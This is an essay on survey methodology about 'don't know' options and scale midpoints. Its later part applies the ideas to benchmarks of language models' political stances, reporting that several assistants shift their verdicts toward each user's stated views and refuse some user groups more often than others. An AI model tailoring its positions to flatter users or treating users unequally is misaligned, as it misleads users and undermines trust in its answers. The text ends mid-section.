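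The three accounts imply different survey designs. If Converse is right, researchers should have offered a "don't know" option to people who keep switching their answers. If Achen is right, they should have asked those people a clearer question. If Zaller and Feldman are right, they should ask several times, or ask about the considerations themselves, because "don't know" would throw away much of what the person thinks. Zaller later judged that the core of a fuller version of the theory had held up, but that the book presenting it had understated the force of opinions that people may be unable to put into words for an interviewer. People with such opinions may well say "don't know" too.

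### Opinions about laws that don't exist

There is more direct evidence that people answer questions they can't have an opinion on. In the most famous example, Sam Gill reported in the trade magazine *Tide* in 1947 that 70 percent of people had given an opinion on a "Metallic Metals Act", which didn't exist. Gill published almost nothing about the sample or the interviews, so the figure is better treated as an anecdote than as an estimate.

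Later researchers ran more careful versions of this test and got lower numbers. George Bishop and colleagues asked people in the Cincinnati area about an invented "Public Affairs Act", and 33 percent took a side, according to Smith. Schuman and Presser asked a national sample about two real but extremely obscure bills, and 26 to 31 percent gave an opinion. Many people still gave opinions on legislation that was fictional or almost unknown, but about two-thirds did not.

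Many of those who did answer had some reason for their answer. One of the two obscure bills was the Monetary Control Act, which dealt with bank regulation. Many people apparently took it for an anti-inflation measure and favoured it because they wanted inflation under control. Their view about inflation was genuine, but it had nothing to do with the bill. Smith points out that such answers can correlate with a person's other attitudes and would probably stay much the same from one interview to the next. If so, Converse's test would count them as real opinions, and a stable answer isn't good evidence that someone has understood the question.

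People also give opinions on real issues they know little about. In a Gallup survey that Smith cites, 96 percent of people had an opinion on how important it was to balance the federal budget. But a quarter didn't know whether the budget was balanced at the time, and another 8 percent wrongly thought it was. Only 3 percent knew that it was in deficit and roughly by how much.

Failing a quiz like this isn't enough reason to discard someone's opinion. Smith gives the example of a free-market conservative who opposes raising the minimum wage without knowing how much it is. Someone who objects to any minimum wage doesn't need to know the amount. But a person who doesn't know what "minimum wage" means may also say no, because raising it sounds like more government. It isn't obvious at what point between these two cases an opinion about the minimum wage becomes an opinion about government in general.

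### How many people take the option

The standard way to study filters is the split-ballot experiment, in which researchers divide a sample at random, give each part a different version of the same question, and compare the answers. Kalton and Schuman (1982), in *The Effect of the Question on Survey Responses*, warn that this usually shows only that wording matters, not which wording is best. Researchers have no record of people's opinions to check the answers against, as they could in principle check a reported hourly wage against payroll records.

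Offering people an explicit "don't know" option reliably leads more of them to say they don't know. Schuman and Presser found that it typically raised the share by 20 to 25 percentage points. A similar experiment in the 1978 General Social Survey asked people to place themselves on a scale from liberal to conservative. Without the option, 4.7 percent said they didn't know, compared with 22.4 percent when it was offered. Survey researchers use the term "floaters" for people who give an opinion when the option is missing but say "don't know" when it is offered. Among people who still gave an opinion, Schuman and Presser found that the split between the two sides usually changed little.

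People are also more likely to say they have no opinion when the filter is worded more sternly. A quasi-filter lists "no opinion" among the answers. A full filter is a separate question, asked first, about whether the person has an opinion. It can be mild ("Do you have an opinion on this?") or stern ("Have you thought enough about this to have an opinion?"). Bishop and colleagues, who published experiments on this in 1983, took the effect to mean that stronger filters give people more encouragement to admit that they don't know.

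Hippler and Schwarz (1988), in *"No opinion"-filters*, suspected that stronger filters were discouraging people from giving their opinions. They showed 320 American students a statement about Russia's intentions, followed by one of these filters or by none, and asked how many further questions the students expected. Students who saw no filter expected about two. Those who saw the strongly worded full filter expected more than seven, thought the questions would be harder, and were less confident of knowing enough to answer them. In fact, a filter usually leads to one simple question.

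Hippler and Schwarz ran a telephone survey in Mannheim, Germany, about whether horror videos harm teenagers. Interviewers began with a filter question, then asked the main question however people had answered the filter. With the stern filter, 25 percent said they hadn't thought much about the issue, and with the mild one, 7 percent said they had no opinion. All of these people then answered the main question.

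This seems to count against filters, though the floaters' answers to the follow-up question could themselves be nonattitudes. Only 29 percent of the floaters thought the videos very harmful, compared with 56 percent of everyone else, so they weren't simply going along with the majority. They weren't choosing evenly among the four answers either, because only one person (3 percent) picked "not at all harmful". About two-thirds chose one of the two answers in between, which may reflect a mild but real opinion or a wish to play safe. With only 35 floaters, we can't tell which.

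A "don't know" option is, if anything, more important in online surveys, because respondents can't volunteer that answer to an interviewer. Van de Maat (2019), in *Public opinion without opinions?*, gave 14 questions in four versions to 5,728 members of a Dutch online panel.

| Version | Average share of questions without a substantive answer |
|---|---|
| "Don't know" in the question and in the list of answers | 16% |
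| "Don't know" in the list of answers only | 14% |
| No such option, but people may skip the question | 1% |
| No such option, and people must answer | 0% |

Mentioning the "don't know" option twice makes little difference, but leaving it out eliminates nearly all no-view answers. People in the third group were told in the instructions that they could skip questions, but they hardly ever did. Skipping is therefore a poor substitute for an explicit option, and a low skip rate is weak evidence of how many people have opinions.

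### An invitation to stop thinking?

Many survey organisations leave the option out, mainly because of a 2002 article by Jon Krosnick and colleagues. They argued that people often satisfice in surveys, meaning that they settle for a good-enough answer to save the effort of finding a better one. "No opinion" is an ideal answer for a tired or bored respondent. If that's why people choose it, offering it loses opinions that a little more thought would have produced.

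Krosnick and colleagues examined nine experiments from three household surveys, conducted around 1990 in person or by telephone. People with little education chose the "don't know" option most often, which fits either theory, since they may also have fewer opinions. But the option was also more popular late in the survey and among people who put little effort into answering. Its popularity late in the survey points to fatigue, since people don't lose their opinions during an interview.

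They also found no sign that the option improved the answers that remained. Answers were no less consistent over time when the option was missing. If a fifth of the answers were coin tosses, and the option removed exactly those, the correlation between two interviews should rise by about a quarter, say from 0.48 to 0.60, which ought to be visible. The improvement would be much smaller if the people who chose the option had weak or muddled opinions, as Smith's continuum suggests they would.

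A Swedish study of attitudes to nuclear power partly supports Krosnick's side. Mikael Gilljam and Donald Granberg (1993) asked one question with a "no opinion" option and later two without it. Most people who had chosen "no opinion" answered the later questions, and their two answers tended to agree, though less closely than those of people who had answered all three questions. This suggests that many people who chose "no opinion" did have attitudes, but weaker or less settled ones than other people's.

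Filters don't reliably remove uninformed people, either. *Effects of Presenting One versus Two Sides of an Issue* found in a split-ballot experiment that mentioning a second side of an issue could still change the results after a filter. Researchers had expected that screening out the uninformed would leave people who were less swayed by how a question was phrased.

Elkjær and Wlezien (2024) revisited the question in *Estimating public opinion from surveys*, with an online experiment that asked 4,810 Americans whether they supported or opposed eight policies. Everyone could skip questions, but only half saw a "don't know" option. People without the option skipped 10 of 19,240 questions, while people with it gave no opinion 2,868 times, or 15 percent of the time. The rate ranged from about 6 percent on the least affected question to 20 percent on capital gains tax and 38.5 percent on the estate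 tax, a federal tax on what people leave when they die. *Public opinion without opinions?* describes a consensus that a full filter yields about 20 percent without an opinion whatever the subject, but the subject clearly matters at least when "don't know" is an option in a list of answers.

The option also changed which policies had majority support. Most people wanted to abolish the estate tax when the option was missing, but "don't know" was the most common answer when it was offered. Over the eight questions, average support fell from 67.3 to 58.8 percent of everyone asked. Among people who took a side, the balance moved by only about one percentage point on average, which could easily be chance. Leaving the option out therefore usually does little harm if the aim is only to learn which side is ahead.

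The changes were larger than average among people who know little about politics. Elkjær and Wlezien asked everyone five factual questions and looked separately at those who got none or one right. On the estate tax, these people split almost evenly when they had to choose. With a "don't know" option, only 39 percent of those who still took a side wanted to keep the tax. Their answers also moved by 7 points on abortion and nearly 6 on an infrastructure bill, both times away from an even split. The best-informed people's answers hardly changed on any of these issues. On abortion and infrastructure, the option reversed whether the least or the best informed appeared more supportive.

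That is roughly what should happen if forced answers are coin tosses, because adding coin tosses to any group pulls it towards 50–50. Evenly split guesses would move the estate tax result from 39 percent to 49 only if about nine in ten of the low-information group were guessing. But the estimated 10-point shift is imprecise. The data are compatible with a shift of anywhere from about 2 to 18 points, so less guessing would also fit. On three of the eight questions, the low-information group didn't move in the predicted direction. Some of those people may have satisficed, or answered from a general attitude, as people did with the Monetary Control Act.

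Elkjær and Wlezien also found that people who had the option and didn't use it were surer of their answers, by 0.2 standard deviations on average and 0.6 on the estate tax. They regard this as evidence against satisficing. It seems weaker than their other evidence, since people with a real but tentative opinion would also be among the first to take the option, which would raise the average confidence of those who remained. One respondent, who said "don't know" about the estate tax and was then asked the same question without that option, wrote that the second answer should count as "forced and therefore invalid".

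The disagreement is narrower than it first appears. On familiar issues, a "don't know" option mostly loses real answers, as Krosnick and colleagues held. On obscure issues, it removes many guesses, particularly from people who know little about politics. Researchers who compare groups with different levels of knowledge have the most reason to include it.

### Where the missing answers come from

People who take the option come mostly from the mild answers, so leaving them out changes the balance of the remaining answers as well as making the sample smaller. Pew Research Center's *How adding a 'Don't know' response option can affect cross-national survey results* (2023) reports experiments in which half of the people in American and Australian online panels were offered the option of saying they had never heard of a foreign leader. When Americans rated India's prime minister, Narendra Modi,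 without that option, 34 percent had "some confidence" in him and 42 percent "not too much". With it, those shares fell by 14 and 17 points, while the shares with a lot of confidence or none at all barely changed.

Australians who rated China's universities against those of other wealthy countries behaved the same way. The share who called them "average" was 47 percent without a "not sure" option and 33 percent with it. So when people have no way to say that they don't know, a sizeable part of what looks like moderate opinion comes from people with little or no opinion. (What else the middle answer can mean is the subject of the next section.)

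Pew found that offering a "don't know" option rarely changed how countries compared. The largest difference was in American confidence in Olaf Scholz, then Germany's chancellor, which differed by 11 points between the two versions. But confidence in him ranged from 16 percent in Argentina to 76 percent in the Netherlands, so the United States was relatively sceptical either way. An 11-point difference would matter much more when comparing countries, or language models, with similar results. Pew is now inclined to offer the option in its online surveys abroad.

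"Never heard of this person" is more informative than a plain "don't know", which people can say for very different reasons. In the 1956 interviews for Converse's panel, people picked from a card with five answers, which ran from strong agreement to strong disagreement with "not sure, it depends" in the middle. "No opinion" wasn't on the card, but interviewers asked people without an opinion to say so, and the researchers coded that reply separately. Smith calculates that over fifteen questions, about 60 percent of the answers that took no side were "no opinion", 34 percent were "not sure, it depends", and the rest were unclear.

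Smith classes that 34 percent as ambivalent, which is a little too broad, since someone who says "it depends" may hold a complete position with conditions. But these people do seem to differ from those with no opinion. On the 1958 question about power and housing, 29 percent of them were very interested in politics, compared with 16 percent of those without an opinion, and 23 percent had been to college, compared with about 4 percent. Converse's model had treated both groups as having no attitude.

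Other studies that Smith reviews put the ambivalent share higher still. In one, Taiwanese women answered six questions about when abortion is acceptable, and about three-quarters of their "don't knows" fitted the pattern of their other answers. Roughly speaking, a woman who accepts abortion for the gravest reasons and rejects it for the slightest may say "don't know" about a reason in between. She has a view on abortion, and her "don't know" helps show where she stops accepting it. A researcher who drops that answer loses this information, and one who scores every "don't know" at the midpoint gives her the same position as people who have never thought about abortion.

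People can also use the option to hide socially unacceptable opinions. Adam Berinsky (2004), cited by Elkjær and Wlezien, found that they did so on subjects such as racial integration. A survey would then overstate support for integration, because opponents would be more likely to say "don't know". The floaters in Mannheim may be a milder case, since they were much less worried about horror videos than everyone else. Leaving them out raises the share who found the videos very harmful from 53 to 56 percent. This error is small, but it would grow if more people said "don't know" or if their views differed more from everyone else's.

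A count of "don't knows" can't show how many people avoided guessing and how many withheld an opinion they had. Researchers can find out more by recording "no opinion" and "it depends" separately, as in the 1956 interviews, or by repeating the question to people who have just said they have no opinion. But some people will make up an answer when asked again, so researchers must still work out which answers reflect nonattitudes.

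## What do people mean when they choose the middle of a scale?

Researchers usually score "neither agree nor disagree" as a position halfway between agreement and disagreement. Some people who choose it hold a moderate view. Many others have no opinion, at least on subjects they know little about, but both groups get the same score.

The scoring assumes that everyone has a position on a single line from strong disagreement to strong agreement, and that cut-off points divide the line into one stretch per answer. Five answers are separated by four cut-offs, c₁ < c₂ < c₃ < c₄, and a person at position x should choose the middle answer when x lies between c₂ and c₃. Averaging the scores also assumes that the answers are equally spaced. Santurkar and colleagues' rule for "neither good nor bad" relies on the same idea.

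A person with no opinion has no position on the scale. Putting such people in the middle pulls the average towards the centre, and it can make two groups look different even when those with an opinion are split the same way in both. Suppose that in a well-informed group of 100, 30 agree with a statement, 60 disagree and 10 say "neither", while in a badly informed group of 100, 10 agree, 20 disagree and 70 say "neither". In both groups, twice as many people disagree as agree. With agreement scored +1, disagreement −1 and "neither" 0, the averages are −0.3 and −0.1, so the informed group looks three times as hostile to the statement. If everyone who said "neither" had no opinion, the groups differ only in how many people had one.

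### Asking people what they meant

For decades, researchers mostly studied midpoints with split-ballot experiments, in which only half the sample got a middle option. More people choose the middle when it is offered, and the balance between the two sides often changes little. Moderate people may have had to pick a side when there was no middle, or people who lean one way may have chosen the middle to save effort (satisficing), and the totals look the same in either case.

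Sturgis, Roberts and Smith, in *Middle Alternatives Revisited*, pointed out another limitation. In many of the early experiments, the middle option was a policy, such as keeping the marijuana laws as they were. Modern scales mostly use "neither agree nor disagree", which is also literally true of someone with no opinion. For example, someone who has never thought about the prime minister's performance neither agrees nor disagrees that the prime minister is doing a good job.

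In the spring of 2008, interviewers visited 3,113 people in Britain and asked each person one of three questions: how satisfied they were with the European Commission, how important it was for Britain to be at the forefront of nanotechnology, or whether the advantages of genetically modified (GM) foods outweighed any dangers. The researchers chose these subjects because they expected many people to have no opinion on them. A printed card showed five answers, with a "neither" in the middle. "Don't know" wasn't on the card, but interviewers recorded it if people said it.

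Anyone who chose the middle was then asked why. The options were "I don't really have an opinion on this issue", "I have an opinion which is right in the middle on this issue", and neither. People who picked "neither" explained their reasons in their own words, and coders sorted the explanations.

| | European Commission | Nanotechnology | GM foods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the middle answer | 30% | 12% | 27% |
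| Of these: no opinion | 79% | 84% | 69% |
| Of these: an opinion in the middle | 18% | 13% | 26% |
| Of these: unclear | 3% | 3% | 5% |
| Opinion in the middle, as a share of everyone asked | 6% | 2% | 7% |

When asked about the European Commission, 29 percent of people said "don't know" outright. Adding those who turned out to have no opinion brings the figure to 52 percent, so most respondents had no opinion on a question that had seemed to show a large moderate bloc.

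Some of the coding of the explanations is debatable. On the European Commission, the coders put 13 people who said they didn't have enough information under "no opinion", although some of them may have considered the question and suspended judgment. They also counted three people as neutral who had said that the Commission didn't have Britain's interests at heart, which sounds like a complaint. These cases are too few to matter much, and 53 to 66 percent of midpoint choosers had themselves picked "I don't really have an opinion" before any coding.

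### Laziness or embarrassment?

The later version of *Middle alternatives revisited* reports that people who chose the midpoint when they had no opinion tended to be more interested in the subject than people who openly said "don't know". We would expect the opposite if they chose the midpoint to save effort. On the European Commission, 45 percent of those who chose the midpoint without an opinion were fairly or very interested in politics, compared with 30 percent of those who said "don't know". The pattern was similar for GM foods and interest in science, but for nanotechnology it was weaker and could be chance.

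People who hid a "don't know" were also better educated than those who admitted it. In the earlier version, Sturgis and colleagues compared people with a degree to people with no qualifications, allowing for age, sex and interest. Graduates' odds of hiding a "don't know" rather than admitting it were 1.9 times as high when the question was about the European Commission, 2.8 times as high for GM foods and 3.2 times as high for nanotechnology.

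The researchers attribute this to embarrassment. People who follow politics feel that they ought to have a view on the European Commission, so those without one choose "neither satisfied nor dissatisfied", which sounds like a view. The researchers call such answers "face-saving don't knows".

Another possibility is that interested, educated people are more willing to follow the instructions and pick an answer from the card. To check this, the researchers asked a fresh sample of 2,084 people the European Commission and GM questions, and printed "don't know" on the card for a random half. On the European Commission, open "don't knows" rose from 24 to 31 percent, but the share choosing the middle barely changed (25 percent without the option, 24 percent with it). Based on the follow-up answers, hidden "don't knows" made up about 20 percent of the sample without the option and 18 percent with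 it. On GM foods, the figures were 20 and 17 percent. The option may have reduced hidden "don't knows" by a few points, but most people with no opinion who chose the middle clearly still did so when "don't know" was on the card.

This makes the rule-following explanation unlikely. It is weaker evidence against the idea that people with no opinion choose "neither" because it's accurate, rather than to save face. Lazy respondents may also have answered the follow-up with "I don't really have an opinion" because it was a quick way to end the conversation. The differences in interest and education are therefore the best evidence against laziness, and they are fairly good evidence.

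In a 2009 paper, Malhotra, Krosnick and Randall Thomas had tested for laziness in another way, by asking people at the midpoint which way they leaned. If those people had been hiding a real preference, moving them off the midpoint should have made the scale better at predicting related attitudes and behaviour. It didn't, and the researchers concluded that "respondents who placed themselves at the midpoint belonged there". Sturgis and colleagues reply that this only shows that midpoint choosers weren't hiding a preference. People with no opinion have no preference to hide, so moving them off the midpoint wouldn't improve the predictions either.

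### What recoding did to the estimates

The case is less clear-cut than the percentages suggest when analysts want to know which kinds of people favour something. *Middle alternatives revisited* fits the same regression twice to answers about the European Commission, first with every midpoint scored as the middle and then with the hidden "don't knows" removed, which cuts the sample from 735 people to 479. Men seem significantly more favourable than women in the first version but not in the second, and the paper describes the same change for people interested in politics. It concludes that the two codings would lead to quite different interpretations.

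That claim is too strong for political interest. The estimated effect fell only from 0.12 to 0.11, while its standard error (a measure of how imprecise the estimate is) rose from 0.06 to 0.08. The result lost its statistical significance because the sample had shrunk by a third. The effect for men fell more, from 0.30 to 0.18, but with standard errors of 0.14 and 0.17 the change may be noise. Recoding the midpoints greatly changed how many people appeared to hold a view, but had much less effect on who appeared to be in favour.

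The topics were also extreme cases, as the researchers acknowledge. Far fewer people have no opinion on abortion than on nanotechnology, so we can't assume that four-fifths of the people who choose the midpoint on an abortion question have no opinion.

### Not decided yet

People can also choose the midpoint while they are still forming an opinion. Raaijmakers, Van Hoof and colleagues (2000), in *Adolescents' midpoint responses on Likert-type scale items*, studied whether young people who chose the midpoint held a neutral view or had no view. A panel of Dutch adolescents and young adults filled in the same political questionnaire twice, three years apart. Every statement had a midpoint, "neither agree nor disagree", and some also had the option "haven't thought about it yet".

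As the youngest respondents got older, they used "haven't thought about it yet" much less and the midpoint slightly more. To see whether people were switching from one answer to the other, the researchers compared the number of people who made each change with the number expected by chance. For example, if 20 percent of the first answers were "haven't thought about it yet" and 30 percent of the second answers were midpoints, chance would produce that combination 6 percent of the time.

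Respondents who first answered "haven't thought about it yet" moved to the midpoint more often than chance would predict, and to either side less often. Those who first chose the midpoint also moved to "haven't thought about it yet" less often than chance would predict. If the two options were interchangeable ways of giving no opinion, people should have moved between them in both directions. Raaijmakers and colleagues infer that many midpoint answers mean "undecided" and come from young people who want to give a proper answer but can't yet.

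That is plausible, though participants were never asked what they had meant. A teenager who starts thinking about a question and arrives at a moderate opinion would change their answer in the same way. Most changes of answer did begin or end at a non-committal option, and only a minority crossed from one side to the other.

The researchers recommend keeping both the "don't know" option and the midpoint, because each gives information about how engaged someone is. Since they can't tell from a written questionnaire which kind of midpoint someone chose, they would score each midpoint twice, once as the middle of the scale and once as a missing value. If both scorings support the same conclusion, the ambiguity doesn't affect it.

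### Taking the middle away

Dropping the midpoint avoids the difficulty of interpreting it, but can skew the results unless people from the middle divide evenly between the two sides or go the way they were already leaning. In six studies of consumer judgments with and without a neutral option, *Coping with Ambivalence* (Nowlis, Kahn and Dhar, 2002) found that they did neither.

A diner might choose the middle of a scale for a restaurant with superb food and terrible service because they feel torn, and for one with average food and service because they feel lukewarm. Nowlis and colleagues found that removing the neutral option changed judgments of things with strong good and bad features more than judgments of things that were average throughout. People also shifted towards whichever option was better on the more important attribute, so the first restaurant should gain if food matters more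 than service. They became more averse to risk too, and the effects depended on how much they enjoyed thinking and how well they tolerated ambiguity.

A forced answer from an ambivalent person probably reflects the consideration that matters most to them, not chance, and leaves out the opposing one. A researcher may want this when predicting a purchase, since the person has to decide anyway. As a measure of attitude, though, it makes a torn person look like a mild supporter, and such errors won't cancel out across a sample if most people rank the considerations the same way.

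Kankaraš and Capecchi (2024), in *Neither agree nor disagree*, gave 1,606 Americans personality statements twice, in random order, once with a midpoint and once without, and compared each person's answers. More than 90 percent of the midpoint answers became a plain "agree" or "disagree", and the rest went to one of the "strongly" options. Where most people agreed with a set of statements, such as those about coping with difficulties, the former midpoint answers also leaned towards agreement.

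They take this as a sign that most people use the midpoint properly. It fits that reading, but someone with no opinion who has to choose would probably also avoid "strongly agree". Their other main evidence comes from a partial credit model, which estimates how likely each answer is at each level of a trait. The midpoint's curve always fell between those of its neighbours. But in this type of model, the curve for a middle category always peaks where the average answer equals that category's number, so the order of the peaks can't confirm the ordering assumption. The height of the peaks is more informative. The midpoint's peak was low for honesty and agreeableness, which suggests that some people chose the midpoint to avoid admitting that they lie or pick fights.

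Still, the contrast with questions about the European Commission makes sense. Most people know roughly how talkative or tidy they are, so when they choose the middle to describe themselves, they are more likely to mean it.

### Keeping the midpoint and finding out what it means

The argument for a midpoint is that people with moderate views need an answer that fits them. Such people made up only 2 to 7 percent of the sample on the three British questions, but removing the midpoint would have misreported all their views, and there should be more of them on familiar subjects. Wang and Krosnick, in *Middle Alternatives and Measurement Validity* (2020), compared question types across six telephone surveys and found that leaving out the middle option made the data worse when that option was "about equally". Kankaraš and Capecchi found that scales with a midpoint were very slightly more reliable,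 though having five options rather than four tends to improve reliability anyway.

Choosing "about equally" means taking a position, unlike choosing "neither", and a person who has never considered the matter can't truthfully choose it. Sturgis and colleagues suggest looking for midpoint labels of this kind, although they didn't test any. For a question about GM foods, "the advantages and dangers are about equal" would be an obvious candidate.

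A scale also needs a separate "don't know", or people without an opinion will have no honest answer except the midpoint. Researchers shouldn't merge the two answers afterwards. Wetzelhütter (2020), in *Scale-sensitive response behavior!?*, varied both options in an online survey with 1,282 respondents and found that those who choose "don't know" may not have a neutral opinion. But the British experiment shows that many people will choose "neither" even when "don't know" is printed, so offering both options is a minimum.

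The more dependable remedy is to ask a follow-up question only of people who chose the middle. Researchers should ask whether these people have an opinion before asking which way they lean, because people with no opinion may make one up if they are asked about leaning first.

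## How much does the coding of "no view" change a model's measured values?

Changing how "no view" is coded can move a model from the most pro-choice of ten to the least, as a benchmark discussed below shows. The shift follows from simple arithmetic.

Suppose a researcher scores answers from 0 to 10 and gives every no-view answer a 5. Let c be coverage and m the mean of the model's verdicts. The verdicts contribute c × m to the overall score and the no-view answers contribute (1 − c) × 5, so

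score = cm + 5(1 − c) = 5 + c(m − 5).

As in the earlier example with ten questions, the score's distance from the centre is proportional to coverage. If a model gives a verdict on one question in five and those verdicts average 1, it scores 5 + 0.2 × (1 − 5) = 4.2, which looks moderate even though its verdicts are close to one end of the scale.

Anyone who knows the coverage c can undo this, because m = 5 + (score − 5)/c. For example, a score of 4.2 at 20 percent coverage gives m = 1. Without the coverage, a reader can't tell whether the 4.2 came from that model or from a moderate model that answers every question.

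Comparisons between groups are harder to correct. If a model answers one group less often than the other, midpoint coding can create a difference that isn't in the verdicts, as with the well-informed and badly informed groups earlier. It can also shrink a real difference. Both happen in Timoneda's study of six assistants.

### Six assistants and five kinds of user

Timoneda borrowed the design from studies of discrimination, in which researchers send employers applications that differ only in what the name suggests about the applicant. Timoneda replaced the applicants with scripted users and the employers with assistants: GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Grok 4.3, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Mistral Small 3.2 and Gemma 4, an open model from Google.

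Each user chats for seven turns and reveals a view on the topic. The strongly conservative user on abortion, for example, calls it murder and wants it banned without exceptions. The user then asks, "So should abortion be legal?" and presses twice for a direct answer, whatever the assistant replies. Abortion, Catalan independence and climate change each have five grades of user opinion, with "undecided" in the middle. The question of whether Nazism was evil has two kinds of user, and the question of whether pineapple belongs on pizza has three. Each topic also has a version in which the user reveals no view. Running every combination 50 times gives 7,500 conversations and 22,500 scored answers.

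The two judge models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, classified each answer as taking a position, refusing, or stating one side as plain fact, which is common on climate change. They counted an answer as a refusal if it described both sides without endorsing either. Both judges are also among the assistants being tested, so they could favour their own developers, but the main results hold when either judge scores alone.

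On abortion, GPT-5.5 refused 7 percent of the time, DeepSeek 76, Mistral 78, Grok 85, Claude 92 and Gemma 100. The table applies the formula to Timoneda's figures for the two most extreme kinds of user. As before, 0 means abortion is completely banned and 10 means it is legal in all cases.

| Assistant | Strong conservatives: share answered | Mean verdict | With refusals at 5 | Strong liberals: share answered | Mean verdict | With refusals at 5 |
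|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 76% | 4.82 | 4.9 | 90% | 8.40 | 8.1 |
| DeepSeek | 16% | 0.09 | 4.2 | 26% | 8.21 | 5.8 |
| Grok | 14% | 0.07 | 4.3 | 24% | 4.05 | 4.8 |
| Mistral | 9% | 6.65 | 5.1 | 31% | 8.35 | 6.0 |
| Gemma | 0% | none | 5.0 | 0% | none | 5.0 |

DeepSeek's verdicts for the two kinds of user differ by eight points. When refusals are counted as 5, the gap shrinks to 1.6 points, and both scores fall between 4 and 6, the range Timoneda preregistered as neutral. On a graph of stance against the user's politics, the line for DeepSeek's verdicts alone rises steeply, while the line that includes refusals stays near the midpoint. The two lines nearly coincide only for GPT-5.5.

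The slope of such a line measures how far an assistant moves towards the user's side with each step from strongly conservative to strongly liberal. When refusals count as 5, DeepSeek's slope falls from 1.53 to 0.36, Grok's from 0.73 to 0.15, and Claude's from 0.30 to 0.02, while GPT-5.5's falls only from 0.79 to 0.70. These reductions are roughly what the formula predicts. For example, DeepSeek answered 24 percent of the time, and 24 percent of 1.53 is 0.37.

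Mistral is an exception. Its coverage is 22 percent, so its slope of 0.43 should fall to about 0.09, but it only falls to 0.20. Mistral's verdicts favour legal abortion whoever is asking, but it gives them to strong liberals more than three times as often as to strong conservatives, so scoring refusals at 5 moves the average for strong conservatives almost to 5, while the average for strong liberals remains nearly a third as far from 5 as before. Mistral therefore seems to adapt its position to the user more than its smaller coverage alone would suggest.

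Dropping refusals has its own problem, which Claude shows best. It answered strong conservatives 35 percent of the time and every other group 5 percent of the time or less. Of its 65 verdicts to users who had revealed a view, 48 went to strong conservatives. An average of Claude's verdicts is therefore mostly a description of how it talks to one kind of user in five. DeepSeek's striking 0.09 also rests on only about 24 answers. (Timoneda computes worst-case bounds for what the missing answers could have been.)

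A refusal may not deserve exactly a 5, either. In a pilot, Timoneda scored 700 answers from an earlier GPT model by hand. The judges later excluded 555 of them, nearly all as refusals. Timoneda had given 347 of these a 5, 203 a 6 and five a 7, for an average of about 5.4. So a human reader saw a slight lean towards legal abortion in more than a third of the excluded answers. All the answers came from one model, so the size of the lean may differ in others.

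An assistant's replies before the direct question can also lean. In an exploratory analysis, the judges scored the replies that the assistants gave while the user was still describing their views. DeepSeek's replies to the user's final summary averaged 2.92 for strong conservatives and 6.91 for strong liberals. If the assistant then refuses to answer the direct question, scoring the refusal as 5 leaves out the much less neutral reply that the user has already read.

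### Pineapple on pizza

The pizza question tests whether these assistants refuse because they can't adopt a position or adapt to a user at all, since no one will accuse a company of bias over the answer. Every assistant moved towards the user's taste, by between 1.72 points per step (Mistral) and 4.34 (Grok). Claude averaged about 4.5 with users who hate pineapple on pizza and 8.2 with users who love it. Timoneda concludes that the assistants' restraint on politics is a policy, not a missing ability. The control does rule out a general inability, but "policy" has to include habits a model picked up in training that no one at the company chose.

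Refusals are rare enough here that how they are coded hardly matters once users have revealed a taste. Counting refusals as 5 lowers Mistral's slope from 2.58 to 2.36 over all three answers in each conversation, and barely changes the other slopes.

When the user had revealed nothing, however, DeepSeek apparently refused the first pizza question 90 percent of the time and Gemma 97 percent. These rates are high largely because they exclude answers on which the judges disagreed. Using GPT-5.5's labels alone, the rates are 18 and 60 percent. The judges disagreed about whether a light-hearted dodge about pizza expresses a view. A refusal rate can therefore depend heavily on the judge, even before anyone decides how to score a refusal.

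### Differences that the coding creates

On climate change, a score of 10 means that the answer calls warming both mainly human-caused and a serious threat, in line with the scientific consensus. When Gemma gave a verdict, it scored close to 10 for all users, averaging 9.47 for strong sceptics and 10 for those who strongly accepted the evidence. But Gemma answered the two groups of sceptics only 52 and 58 percent of the time, and nearly always answered everyone else. Coding refusals as 5 lowers its average for strong sceptics to about 7.5, as if it had told them that the threat was overblown.

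Scoring refusals at 5 raises Gemma's slope on climate change from 0.20 to 0.69. Grok's slope stays at 0.56 because Grok refused nobody. Grok did shift its answers towards the sceptics' views, and in about a quarter of its answers to them it called the warming mostly natural and the threat exaggerated. Yet this coding makes Gemma appear to accommodate sceptics more than Grok does. Refusing sceptics is also unequal treatment, but it belongs in the results as a difference in coverage.

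A judge can also assign a 5 for reasons unrelated to the assistant's view. When the scripted user asked for a straight answer on whether Nazism was evil, most assistants replied "Yes." The judges saw the answer without the question, so they couldn't tell what it affirmed, and often one gave a 5 and the other a 0. Gemma's average condemnation of Nazism at that point in the conversation was 5.26 out of 10, and it rose to 10 when Timoneda scored the one-word answers in context.

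That error was easy to notice because the result was absurd, but a similar one on gun control would have been much harder to spot. Claude Opus 4.8 scored both a bare "Yes" and a bare "No" to free access to guns as 5, while GPT-5.5 scored "Yes" as 0 and "No" nearly always as 6. The two judges' scores on gun control correlated at only 0.40, compared with 0.92 over all the questions. GPT-5.5's scores showed Grok clearly adjusting its position on guns to the user's position on abortion, but in Claude's scores the effect was a quarter as large and could have been chance.

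Midpoint coding can also hide a change between versions of a product. Timoneda ran the abortion script on the older Grok 3 in February 2026 and kept the conversations. With refusals coded as 5, the average falls only slightly, from 5.10 for Grok 3 to 4.72 for Grok 4.3, while the average verdict for strong liberals falls from 9.24 to 4.41. Grok 4.3 no longer sides with liberal users, and it answers both groups of conservatives more often than Grok 3 did.

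### An imaginary number for refusals

A refusal can also have its own place on the scale. In *Think Again! The Effect of Test-Time Compute on Preferences, Opinions, and Beliefs*, Kour, Nakash and colleagues (2025) wrote roughly 400 questions on 20 subjects, from abortion to sports, and asked ten models each question five times. On two-sided issues, the five graded answers score −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. Every question also has the option "Refused".

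One of their measures, reliability, tracks how much a model's five answers to the same question differ. To calculate it, they score a refusal as 0.5i, where i is the imaginary unit, the square root of −1. If the scale is a horizontal line, a refusal lies half a unit above its centre, so by Pythagoras the distance between a refusal and an answer with score p is √(p² + 0.25).

| Distance from a refusal to | Refusal at 0.5i | Refusal at 0 |
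|---|---|---|
| Neutral (0) | 0.50 | 0 |
| Agree or disagree (±0.5) | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| Strongly agree or strongly disagree (±1) | 1.12 | 1 |

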